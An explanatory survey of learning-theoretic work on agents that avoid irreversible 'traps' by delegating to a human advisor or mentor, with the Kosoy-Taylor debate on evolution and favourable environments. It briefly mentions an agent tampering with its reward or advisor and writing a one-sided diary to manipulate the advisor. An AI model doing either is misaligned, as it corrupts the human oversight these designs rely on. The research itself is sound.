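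In other environments, the agent delegates to the advisor whenever every action has an expected loss above 1/(βt^(1/3)) under its current beliefs. Over t steps, the agent's own choices lose at most about t^(2/3)/β. The advisor isn't perfect, so each delegation loses about 1/β. The agent delegates around t^(2/3) times, so these losses also add up to about t^(2/3)/β. Both totals go to zero if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

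The advisor can be uncertain about the environment. If a Bayes-optimal agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent eventually does as well as any policy could, judged by those beliefs. Kosoy considers this arguably the best one can expect, because the two-button problem recurs wherever the advisor lacks the relevant knowledge.

### A merely sane advisor

A human expert might reliably avoid disasters without being anywhere near a maximiser. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy let the agent see the reward itself and restricted the environments to finite MDPs. In return, the advisor only has to avoid traps and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal action. The 2019 version of the definition calls an advisor *ε-sane* if, in every state, it

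- never takes an action that is a trap, and
- has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal for every sufficiently patient agent.

With ε = 0.1, the advisor in the three-action example might take the useless action almost nine times out of ten. An agent that copied the advisor's most frequent choice would get no reward, but one that sees rewards can delegate until the advisor chooses the rewarded action, which takes fewer than ten attempts on average.

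The new condition is stricter in one respect, since a sane advisor never walks into a trap, while a soft maximiser has a tiny chance of doing so. Kosoy soon generalised the setting to allow a small chance of disaster.

The 2017 post also allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable, for instance because the agent has tampered with them. The agent treats these states as if they gave a reward of 0 forever, so they become traps that the advisor must also avoid. Kosoy wrote that this requirement was still unrealistic for humans. The requirement also excludes the application Kosoy cared about most, an AI that averts catastrophes, because the advisor would already have to be able to avert them.

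In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen asked whether the result covered only ergodic MDPs, which contain no traps. One of the proofs assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, but this doesn't mean that it can get back. For example, the agent can reach hell from the room with the panel but can't leave it.

### Sampling a hypothesis and checking it with the advisor

The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper is a cautious form of posterior sampling. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. It then repeats the following steps:

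1. It draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for T steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would never take this action according to some hypothesis still in play. If there is such a hypothesis, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

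If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, for the rest of the T steps it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the advisor if none does.

As long as the agent hasn't discarded the truth, the real advisor might take any action that passes the check, so the action isn't a trap. The agent discards the truth with probability at most η(N − 1).

Under ordinary posterior sampling, the earlier agent with steady work worth 0.9 per step would sooner or later pull the untried lever. Suppose that the lever is equally likely to lead to Heaven or Hell, that the advisor would pull it with probability 0.1 per step if it led to Heaven, and that η is 0.05. When the agent samples the Heaven hypothesis, the best action is to pull the lever, but under the Hell hypothesis the advisor would never do so, so the agent delegates to the advisor. Each time the advisor keeps working instead,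 the odds of Heaven fall by a tenth. After 28 such delegations, the agent drops the Heaven hypothesis and works without further help. The agent never pulls a lever that leads to Hell, but if the lever leads to Heaven, there is about a 5% chance that the agent gives up on it too early and loses 0.1 per step.

### The regret bound and the horizon

Kosoy proved that, for γ close enough to 1, the regret in each of the N environments is at most

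C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (B + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, C is an unspecified constant, and B is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a non-fatal mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses. B plays the role that the diameter plays in MDPs without traps. The number of states doesn't appear directly, because the agent learns about hypotheses and doesn't have to watch the advisor in every state.

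The bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable even though it can contain traps, but the bound shrinks slowly. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, B = 9 and C = 1, it drops below 1, the most any agent can lose, only at horizons above 460 million steps. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. Doubling the number of hypotheses requires a horizon more than 64 times as long for the same bound. Part of this dependence comes from the proof, in which Kosoy bounds the average regret over the hypotheses and multiplies by N to cover the worst one.

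The agent must know its horizon in advance because the best settings of η and T depend on it. A small η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it also makes the agent delegate more and learn more slowly. A large T reduces the number of policy switches, each of which can lose up to about B steps' reward, but makes the agent follow a wrong hypothesis for longer. The losses balance when η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows like its inverse. Ignoring other factors, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives η = 0.1 and T = 10, and one of 100 million steps gives η = 0.01 and T = 100. If η were fixed, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis and falling into a trap would not shrink as the horizon grows.

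Delegation becomes rare because the agent delegates only when it will learn something. If it delegates instead of taking the action it has chosen, its hypotheses disagree about the advisor. Under the sampled hypothesis, which has probability at least η, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε. Under another hypothesis, also with probability at least η, the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore yields, on average, information of order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so it can delegate about ln N/(ηε) times. With N = 10, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300 times, up to a constant, in 100 million steps. The agent can't delegate forever, because copying a sane advisor can have linear regret. For example, every arm of a bandit is safe, so an advisor who picks arms at random is ε-sane for small ε, but copying it has linear regret.

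### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Kosoy's 2019 theorem requires the environment to be one of a finite list of finite MDPs. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) let the environment be any member of a countable class, which can be the class of all computable environments. Their agent has a *mentor* instead of an advisor, and the mentor never needs to act optimally.

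The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches β, say 95%. (This β is unrelated to the soft maximiser's.) It then applies maximin to these models, finding the policy whose lowest value among them is highest. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the sampled mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if its worst-case value is 0.

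Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum, so the agent never sees a reward of 0, though it considers one possible. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get from the same history, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero.

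Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent itself is ever the one to make E happen for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. To define c, consider a world that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Its prior probability is c times w. Until E happens, no observation can change the odds between the two worlds. If β is high enough, this world stays on the list of plausible ones, and every action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses something else or defers.

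This is the construction behind the dogmatic prior, but here the agent takes such threats seriously for every unprecedented event and relies on the mentor to show which new things are worth doing. The designers don't need to describe E or even have thought of it.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If c is 0.001 and w is 0.5, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.999995. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 1 − β must be below 10⁻³⁵. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that the true environment has gained weight by the time the agent takes over. The agent is intractable except with very simple model classes, and there is no bound on how long it takes to reach the mentor's level. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen added that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to surpass the mentor.

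The agent can surpass the mentor in easy cases. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaced the maximin step with an ordinary average. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. It hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly get longer.

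Unlike the 2020 paper, this one gives a rate. Over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret, but it leaves out the loss from an earlier trap, as does the gap in asymptotic optimality. Protection from traps comes from a separate result. If L is large enough for the complexity of an event, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required.

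The share of time a mentor is in control also falls slowly. With γ = 0.99, an agent at step one million starts a random handover after about every 100 steps it controls, and each handover lasts about 230 steps. A mentor is therefore in control around 70% of the time. By step one trillion, the share is about 4%.

Kosoy's agent comes close to the best possible policy, but needs an advisor who sometimes acts optimally. The agents with mentors need less from the mentor but have weaker guarantees. They can't tell good novelty from bad, and Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent will miss achievements that no mentor could reach. In later work on asking for help, an agent can apply what a mentor does in one situation to similar ones.

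### The half-built reactor

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the advisor assumption in a 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research agenda. An advisor who is sane when acting alone may not be sane in situations the agent has created. For example, if the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and delegates the next step to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors, the advisor won't know which actions are safe.

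The objection applies directly to the definition of an ε-sane advisor, which has to avoid traps in every state, including the half-built reactor. Kosoy's agent only takes actions that the advisor has a positive probability of taking, so it only reaches states that the advisor could have reached alone. But these can include states that the advisor would almost never reach. If the advisor would take each of fifty steps with a probability of 0.1, it would complete the sequence alone with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Experience of how the advisor normally behaves is no evidence of its judgement at the end of such a sequence.

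Cohen and Hutter's coin example contains a harmless version of the same problem. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. A mentor who tosses a fair coin would rarely cause E alone. With the agent involved, E is certain to happen eventually, because the agent prefers heads. By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that completes E. So in most runs, the agent brings the observer close to 99% sure, and the mentor completes E with an ordinary toss. If E were a catastrophe, it would still happen, even though the mentor took the last step. Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe when they inherit the consequences of other policies' actions.

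Kosoy accepted that the problem is real and extended it. Even if an agent behaved exactly like the advisor, its plan would be hidden inside it, so the advisor couldn't take over halfway through. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary, writing down its reasoning as fully as possible. The diary counts as part of the environment, so the agent, which may only do what the advisor might do, has to keep it too. If the advisor would never build a reactor without a written explanation of reactors, the agent may not either. Taylor replied that this is essentially the same as requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy partly agreed, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning rule rather than from a separate technique.

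The diary makes the 2019 assumptions more plausible. In that model the advisor's choice depends only on the visible state, and the diary puts the plan into the state. But Kosoy said the idea still needed a formal analysis, and gave no theorem showing that an advisor who is sane with its own diary stays sane with one the agent has written. The agent might write a convincing but wrong explanation. Kosoy conceded in 2019 that the defence against manipulation is insufficient, because the agent could list every argument the advisor might find for a plan and leave out every argument against it. The diary also limits the agent to plans that the advisor can follow.

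Kosoy has also suggested replacing the strict test of what the advisor might do with a limit on how far the agent's policy may depart from the advisor's. This would address the sequence of fifty unlikely steps, since the agent could no longer string together many actions that the advisor would rarely take. In practice, though, the agent would have to learn the advisor's policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a limit can fail to restrain an agent when the policy it must stay close to is only a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do.

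## Evolution and the case for judging agents in the actual world, since 2018

An advisor who avoids traps must get that knowledge from somewhere, and animals get part of it from evolution. In 2018 Kosoy and Taylor disagreed about what the evolution of intelligence implies for a theory of good agents. Kosoy thought it favoured guarantees of success in the actual environment, while Taylor thought an agent that only does well on average, under a suitable prior, could equally have evolved.

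### The exchange

Kosoy's 2018 research agenda defines intelligence as the ability to make choices that effectively promote one's goals in an environment one doesn't fully know. It lists AIXI's lack of useful regret bounds as a flaw. When Kosoy raised the two-button problem, Taylor answered that a theory shouldn't rule out either world, and should instead drop the guarantee and use something like AIXI with a fixed prior.

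Kosoy replied that such a theory would leave two facts hard to explain. Intelligent agents outcompete agents that run on instinct, and abilities that evolved in a fairly narrow setting work far outside it. Humans, for example, evolved in prehistoric conditions but landed on the Moon. Both facts make sense if intelligence is effective in all or most environments. If intelligence only means high average performance over a vast range of possible worlds, it isn't clear why it should work in this one.

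Taylor suggested that if an AIXI-like animal with some simple prior does well in our world, evolution may produce that animal, even though its decision rule guarantees nothing in other worlds. Kosoy objected that the animal's success would be a coincidence, since many simple priors lead to Bayesian paranoia. Taylor disagreed, because evolution selects a prior that works from many simple ones.

Kosoy accepted this, but thought it didn't explain why a simple prior that works in the actual world exists at all. If physics is simple, an agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing it. Kosoy knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power, such as animals.

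### Where the steps are open to doubt

Kosoy's starting point, that intelligence beats instinct, is true of humans and mammoths but not of life in general, since bacteria and grasses do very well without brains. The claim should specify when the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks.

The argument from the Moon landing depends on what intelligence is made of. Kosoy reasoned that if intelligence is a collection of unrelated tricks, trial and error on prehistoric problems should produce something that solves only those problems. If it has a simple core that works on a much wider range of problems, trial and error has a fair chance of finding that core. Another participant in the discussion suggested that intelligence could be something in between, a large collection of innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The human body is similar, with many broadly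 useful features but no simple core. On that view, the Moon landing is less surprising and is weaker evidence for a general guarantee.

Taylor's step from "evolution tries many priors" to "the animal does well here" also has a gap. Selection can test a prior only in situations that ancestors met. If two animals agree about everything in their ancestral surroundings but disagree about a lever that nobody has ever pulled, they leave equally many offspring, so selection can't favour the one that is right about the lever. Taylor's mechanism therefore explains competence only in familiar conditions. Explaining the Moon landing also requires the assumption that simple priors which fit the old conditions tend to fit new ones.

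Kosoy later accepted much of Taylor's point when describing the sort of prior evolution should be expected to find. The prior should be short, since evolution would otherwise be unlikely to find it, and it should give the true environment a high probability. But Kosoy added that it must also be approximately learnable, because otherwise an animal with good beliefs might still perform badly.

I think Kosoy is right that the existence of a simple and usable prior needs explaining. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) shows how hard it is to get both properties from the theory of simplicity alone. The simplicity prior depends on the choice of programming language, and it is uncomputable. The usual reply to the first problem is that priors built on different languages converge as data comes in, and the usual reply to the second is to use computable approximations. Neth argues that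 these replies conflict, because the approximations don't always converge.

The explanation for why usable priors exist need not be part of the definition of intelligence. A bird's wing works partly because air has a certain density, but a good wing doesn't have to provide lift in most possible atmospheres. Priors could likewise be usable because of a fact about our physics. One could also argue that in a world without usable priors, nobody would have evolved to ask why they exist, but this doesn't tell us which features of our world make them usable.

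### Individual luck and shared luck

Both sides appeal to what evolution would produce. Biologists and economists have worked out much of this for simple choices under risk, and the answer depends on whether members of a population have good and bad luck separately or together.

Suppose each generation lives for one year. A risky type leaves 2.4 offspring in a good year and none in a bad one, with equal probability, and a safe type always leaves 1.1. If each animal has its own good or bad year, half of a large risky population has a good year each generation, so the population grows by a factor of 1.2 and overtakes the safe type. If all the animals share the same year, the first bad one wipes out the risky type, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten generations. Its *expected* size after ten generations is still 6.2 times the starting population, compared with 2.6 times for the safe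 type, because it grows more than 6,000-fold if all ten years are good.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, built a theory of risk preferences on this difference. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give the formulas for a type that leaves f₁ or f₂ offspring with equal probability. Its long-run growth rate is

- ln((f₁ + f₂)/2) if luck is individual, and
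- (ln f₁ + ln f₂)/2 if luck is shared.

When luck is shared, the yearly growth factors multiply, so long-run growth depends on their geometric mean, √(f₁f₂). This is lower than the ordinary average whenever f₁ and f₂ differ, and it is zero if either factor is zero.

A lineage can beat both types by splitting its offspring. If a fraction x takes the risk, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.1 + 1.3x in a good year and 1.1(1 − x) in a bad one. The geometric mean is highest at x = 1/13, or about 8%. The two factors are then 1.2 and 1.015, and the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.104 per generation. An agent maximising its average number of offspring would set x to 1, and a maximin agent would set it to 0.

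The mixed lineage has only a small advantage over playing safe. After 1,000 generations it is typically about 33 times as large as a safe lineage that started at the same size, but the safe lineage still has about a 10% chance of being larger.

Sinn's *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2003) offers a proof that a population maximising expected logarithmic utility almost certainly displaces any population with other risk preferences. Heller and Nehama apply the logarithm only to shared risk and use ordinary averaging for individual risk. They also give an equivalent description: agents maximise their expected offspring *relative to the rest of the population*. In the lineage that risks 8%, a risk-taker has 2.4/1.2 = 2 times the average number of offspring in a good year and none in a bad one. A safe member has 0.92 times the average in a good year and 1.08 times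 in a bad one. The expected value is 1 for both, so neither can gain by switching.

Under these rules, as Robson noted, selection can favour a dominated gamble, one that looks plainly worse to the individual. Suppose a gamble pays 2.3 offspring or none with equal odds, and each animal's luck is independent. The animals that take it multiply by 1.15 per generation on average. They outlast those that take a gamble of 2.4 or none in which all win or lose together, although an animal that counted only its own offspring would prefer the 2.4.

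Robatto and Szentes objected in 2013 that the contrast depends on treating generations as separate steps. If birth and death rates don't depend on age, and a shared environment switches the population's growth rate between r₁ and r₂, then over time the population grows at the plain average of the two, so shared risk does no extra harm. Robson and Robalino answer that the contrast usually returns when birth or death rates depend on age, for instance because animals need time to mature. A later paper by Robatto and Szentes, *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, separates changes in birth and death rates from natural disasters. A trap is more like a disaster, which cuts the population at once, than like a change in rates.

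### Seeds in the desert and boxes in the laboratory

Desert annuals face shared luck, because one drought can kill all the seedlings in an area. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what fraction of a plant's seeds should germinate each year. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* (2023) describes a simple case. A seed that germinates produces Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability V. If good years come independently with probability p, the fraction that maximises long-run growth is

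(pY − V)/(Y − V),

provided that pY is larger than V.

With p = 0.5, Y = 10 and V = 0.9, the best fraction is 45%. If all the seeds germinate, the lineage dies out in the first bad year, and if none do, it shrinks by 10% a year. At 45%, it grows by about 57% a year in the long run.

Biologists call this *bet-hedging*, accepting a lower average in return for less variation. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (2019) calls delayed germination the classic example and says that field research has clearly demonstrated it in these plants. Dan Cohen's model also predicts that more seeds germinate where good years are more common, and field studies have supported this.

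A reserve of dormant seeds also changes which other risks are worth taking. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (2020) studies plants that can germinate early or late within a season. Early germination can have the highest average yield, but without dormancy, a lineage that always germinates early dies out the first time a season starts late. The more seeds stay dormant from year to year, the larger the share of the rest that should germinate early, because a late start then destroys only part of a year's seeds instead of ending the lineage.

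Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 experiment in which Oprea and Robalino tested whether people dislike shared risk more than individual risk. Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. The subject earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25 boxes, but subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

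Subjects were more cautious when the same laser determined the payoffs of 30 other people, although their own odds were unchanged. This happened both when a subject chose the stack height for everyone and when the others' stacks were already fixed. The extra caution disappeared when the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so that the laser tended to hit that stack when it missed the others. The increase in caution was statistically significant but tiny. In the version where one subject chose for everyone, the estimated change in risk aversion corresponds to about a fifth of a box. The results fit Robson's theory, though people could dislike losing together for reasons other than ancestral droughts.

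### When learning beats instinct

A plant's germination fraction can be fixed, like an instinct. In *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, Lo and Zhang (2021) instead let behaviour depend on information. In their example, animals build shelters either by a river or on a plateau, and all of them experience the same weather. Animals by the river leave c offspring in a sunny year and none in a rainy one, while the reverse holds on the plateau.

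When animals have no useful information about the coming year, the fastest-growing lineage builds by the river with a probability equal to the chance of sun. This is *probability matching*, which Brennan and Lo had analysed in 2011. If three years in four are sunny and c is 3, the matching lineage grows by about 71% per generation. An individual animal that always chose the river would be right 75% of the time instead of 62.5%, but a lineage that always did so would die out in the first rainy year.

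If the animals do have information, the best lineage matches its behaviour to the probability of sun given that information. It behaves like a Bayesian with logarithmic utility, although no animal in the model reasons. Its behaviour tracks reproductive success, which may not require an accurate picture of the world.

The population as a whole also follows Bayes' rule. A type's share of the next generation is its current share times its number of offspring per animal, divided by the population average. Suppose half the animals belong to a type that chooses the river with probability 0.8, and half to a type that does so with probability 0.5. After one sunny year, the shares are 62% and 38%. An observer who began with even odds on "80% chance of sun" and "50% chance of sun" would reach the same figures. Taylor's idea that evolution selects a prior can therefore be taken fairly literally.

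The model also shows when Kosoy's claim about instinct holds. If past years carry no information about the next one, learning is useless, so a fixed instinct is best. Suppose instead that the chance of sun is 80% in half of all years and 20% in the other half, and an animal can find out which kind of year is coming. Lineages that use this information grow by 0.61c per generation, against 0.5c for the best instinct, so they win easily if getting it doesn't reduce their number of offspring. If getting it reduces that number by more than about 17.5%, instinct wins.

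Lo and Zhang also simulated environments that drift over time. For most combinations of drift and environmental memory, the fastest-growing lineages used information from only the last one or two generations, even though a longer memory carried no penalty.

Robson and Robalino give an example in which inherited knowledge beats learning. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these odds. An animal that observes one trial of each and picks the better, tossing a coin if they tie, chooses B a third of the time. It averages 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for an animal born preferring A. If each animal's luck is independent, then starting from equal numbers, the animals born preferring A outnumber the learners two to one after ten generations. Their preference reflects the experience of many ancestors, which is far more than one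 animal can collect. Learning does better where local conditions change too quickly for selection to keep up.

### Disasters that are rare

Robson and Robalino consider a shared catastrophe that has a 1% chance of striking each year and kills 97% of the population when it does. It adds only about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death but lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points. They point out that such events could easily leave no trace in the geological record. They also cite genetic evidence that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago.

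The logarithm of the share of survivors goes to minus infinity as that share goes to zero, so in the very long run a risk of total extinction outweighs any gain. But selection may not act for long enough to produce this result. Stearns (2000) warns that when bad years are rare, risk-prone types can outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations.

Suppose a reckless type and a cautious type start in equal numbers. The reckless type multiplies by 1.2 per generation and the cautious type by 1.1, but each generation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills every reckless animal. After 100 generations there is a 90% chance that no disaster has happened, in which case the reckless animals outnumber the cautious ones 6,000 to 1. If the habitat holds only a few thousand animals, the cautious type has probably vanished by then, and a disaster would kill the whole population.

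Geometric-mean growth is also an imperfect guide in finite populations. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated two shrinking populations that each began with 100 individuals. Each generation, one population's size changed by a factor of 0.8 or 0.79, and the other's by a factor of 0.6 or 1.0. The steadier population has the higher geometric mean (0.795 against 0.775), and it was more likely to survive the first 30 generations. But after about 40 generations, the more variable population was more likely to still be alive, although survival was by then very unlikely for both.

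*Beyond the (geometric) mean* (Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich, 2024) questions the rule that bet-hedging evolves exactly when it has the higher geometric mean. Okabe and colleagues report that their prediction of which type takes over can reverse in a population of about 100 when the geometric means differ by about 0.01. The geometric mean of the lineage that risks 8% of its offspring is only 0.004 higher than that of the safe lineage, so a small population may well never evolve that hedge.

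### Selection and the two criteria

Selection depends on what happens in the actual world, not on the offspring an animal would have had under other laws of physics. In this respect, Kosoy is right that an account of evolved intelligence has to be about success in the actual world. But that success doesn't require success in most environments. In its original region, selection favoured the lineage that builds by the river 75% of the time, but the same lineage would shrink by about 1.3% per generation in a region where only one year in four is sunny.

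Taylor is right that selection can produce agents that act as if they were averaging. But that average weights good and bad years by how often they actually occur, and when the whole population shares the same luck, it is an average of the logarithm of reproductive success. These models don't favour an animal for doing well under AIXI's much broader average unless the same behaviour also helps it in the actual world.

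One guarantee holds in every environment, but it applies to the population, not to each individual. Suppose a large population starts with N types in equal numbers, and each type grows independently. The whole population is then always at least 1/N as large as it would have been if everyone had belonged to the best type. This holds even for the two buttons. If half the animals press A and half press B, half reach Heaven and can multiply there. Over 1,000 generations, the population's growth rate is only about 0.07 percentage points lower than if everyone had known the right button.

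The animals in Hell don't benefit from this, and a single agent can't press both buttons. The guarantee also fails if one animal's press sends the whole population to Hell. Selection among lineages can't have bred caution about such a danger, because no lineage would have survived to pass the caution on.

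## Favourable environments and safe starting policies, since 2018

Kosoy's 2018 research agenda compares an agent with an advisor to a child, who explores a great deal and trusts an adult to keep it out of traps. Parents learned about dangers from their own parents, but humanity as a whole had no advisor. It inherited some knowledge through its genes, but evolution had no teacher either. Some first learner must have avoided traps without a warning from anyone, and a theory that relies on advisors doesn't explain how.

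Kosoy hypothesises that our world is *favourable*, meaning that random or small-scale behaviour seldom does global, permanent damage. One person or a small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on trying something unusual at the same time. If someone eats a poisonous mushroom, the others survive and learn from it, so human history roughly resembles episodic learning, with each life as one episode. Kosoy also notes that in billions of years of random genetic change, no gene has destroyed all life on Earth, which suggests that such destruction is hard to cause.

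The hypothesis holds only if the chance of global damage is extremely small. If each new experiment had a one in a million chance of causing such damage, a million experiments would have a 63% chance of causing it.

### Learning in layers

Kosoy also sketched a version for learners that become more powerful over time. It assumes a sequence of learners A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, for which the environment meets these conditions:

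1. A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step.
2. A₀ runs for T₀ steps, where ε₀T₀ is much less than 1. A₁ then takes over, updates on everything A₀ observed, and falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁.
3. The same holds for A₂ after A₁, and for every later learner.

Evolution could be A₀, humanity A₁, and an individual or small group A₂, perhaps with an AI after that. If ε₀ is one in a billion per step and A₀ runs for a million steps, its total risk is 0.1%. The assumption is only that A₁ is safe once it has A₀'s observations, and it might be reckless if it had to start from nothing.

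A small risk in each layer can add up to a large one over many layers. With a 1% risk in each, the chance of getting through 100 layers is only 37%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each layer, the total risk stays below 2% however many layers there are.

### Taylor's objections

Taylor thought this picture gave too much weight to trial and error. Governments restricted CFCs, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, using scientific and policy knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Avoiding nuclear war also takes continual thought, since nobody can test theories of deterrence by starting wars. The historical record isn't very reassuring either, because most species have gone extinct. Taylor also wouldn't be satisfied with an outcome in which 99% of humans died, even if the rest could rebuild.

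Kosoy answered that "learning" here means only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start, so it includes reasoning. People already know enough from earlier layers to see that nuclear war is a bad idea. The remaining question is which kinds of environment reliably provide such knowledge before the danger arrives. Kosoy also thought the ozone layer was weak evidence against favourability, because CFCs don't let a small group easily destroy humanity, and governments acted only when some damage was already apparent. A danger that people must handle correctly the first time is different, and Kosoy speculated that the hypothesis offers little comfort about advanced AI.

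Taylor also had a more technical objection about posterior sampling. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that nuclear war would be good, for instance because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. A posterior sampler would then start a war with 5% probability in each episode, just as it would sooner or later pull the untested lever.

Taylor didn't object to studying environments that give enough warning. But anyone who runs an algorithm in our world needs it to be safe here, and Taylor expected our world not to be one of those environments.

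### Physical reasons for optimism

Taylor thought our universe has specific features that help agents avoid traps. Physical laws are the same everywhere, so an experiment in one place is informative about others. They are also local, and most effects of an action fade into heat after a while. In the butterfly effect, a small change alters the weather months later, but it does so unpredictably, so an agent can treat the result as noise. Where small changes have large and predictable effects, as in a computer, some agent has often built the system and understands important things about it.

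Small things can also model large ones, as a city can model a nation. When many agents try different strategies, the successful agents can take over the resources of those that fail.

Kosoy summarised several of these features as *effective reversibility*, meaning that humanity as a whole can recover from most actions as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power. One could measure that power by how far behaviour departs from some baseline.

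Kosoy suggested that the prevalence of analytic functions in physics may be another reason for optimism. These are smooth functions whose values on a small interval determine their values everywhere. A computer program, by contrast, can contain an "if" clause that makes the thirteenth round fatal after twelve harmless ones. If dangers follow analytic laws, an agent could in principle predict them from safe experiments, though small measurement errors can grow quickly when it extrapolates.

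The discussion also included an objection from thermodynamics. Our universe can never return to an earlier low-entropy state, so a theory that assumes agents can avoid irreversible changes seems to exclude it. A partial answer is that irreversible changes, like mixing cream into coffee, needn't be traps. Kosoy added that the environment can be effectively reversible as long as a lasting source of usable energy, such as the sun, lets living things repair damage. The theory could perhaps also allow irreversible changes that stay local, if there is enough space elsewhere.

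### When a safe base policy is a real assumption

Defining a favourable class of environments as one in which some *base policy* avoids traps hardly restricts anything, as Kosoy pointed out. Every learnable class meets the condition, because its own learning algorithm can serve as the base policy.

The assumption is more informative if it limits the base policy, such as to policies that need little computation, as Kosoy suggested, or to one policy fixed in advance. If the base policy must choose its actions uniformly at random, it ends up in Hell at least half the time in both button worlds, so the assumption excludes both without favouring either button. But the assumption then also excludes a narrow mountain path, where a random walker would soon fall off, even though ordinary walkers are safe. A realistic base policy has to be closer to how people or animals normally behave.

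One could also assume that, by the time people face a danger, they will know enough to avoid it. This assumption concerns the prior as a whole rather than a single environment, because a warning sign helps only if the same sign doesn't appear in other possible environments where the path is safe and turning back is fatal. Kosoy wasn't sure that the assumption amounts to more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

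*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later account of the programme, outlines a more definite approach, the *expanding safety envelope*. The agent starts with a set of actions it knows to be safe and explores using only those. If it observes evidence that other actions are safe, it adds them to the set. For example, the agent can learn which of two buttons to press if it can safely walk down a corridor to a reliable label, but in a room with nothing but two buttons, the set never grows. One can then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it could discover to be safe in this way. With a rich prior, though, the agent can establish safety only approximately.

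The same essay makes a narrower favourability assumption, that running most programs causes no irreversible harm. An agent that survives long enough can then learn most facts about computations by experiment and use them to plan in an external world that does contain traps. This assumption brings Taylor's point about reasoning into the theory, since simulating a nuclear war is safe even though starting one isn't.

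### Staying close to the base policy

Suppose a base policy is known to enter traps rarely, but otherwise doesn't achieve much. An agent can try to improve on it without departing from it too far. Let e be the probability that a plan chosen by the base policy enters a trap. If the agent makes no plan more than k times as likely as the base policy does, its own probability of entering a trap is at most

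k × e.

This follows because the probability of each fatal plan has grown by a factor of at most k, so their sum has too. With e = 0.000001 and k = 1,000, the bound, ke, is 0.001. The agent doesn't have to know which plans are fatal.

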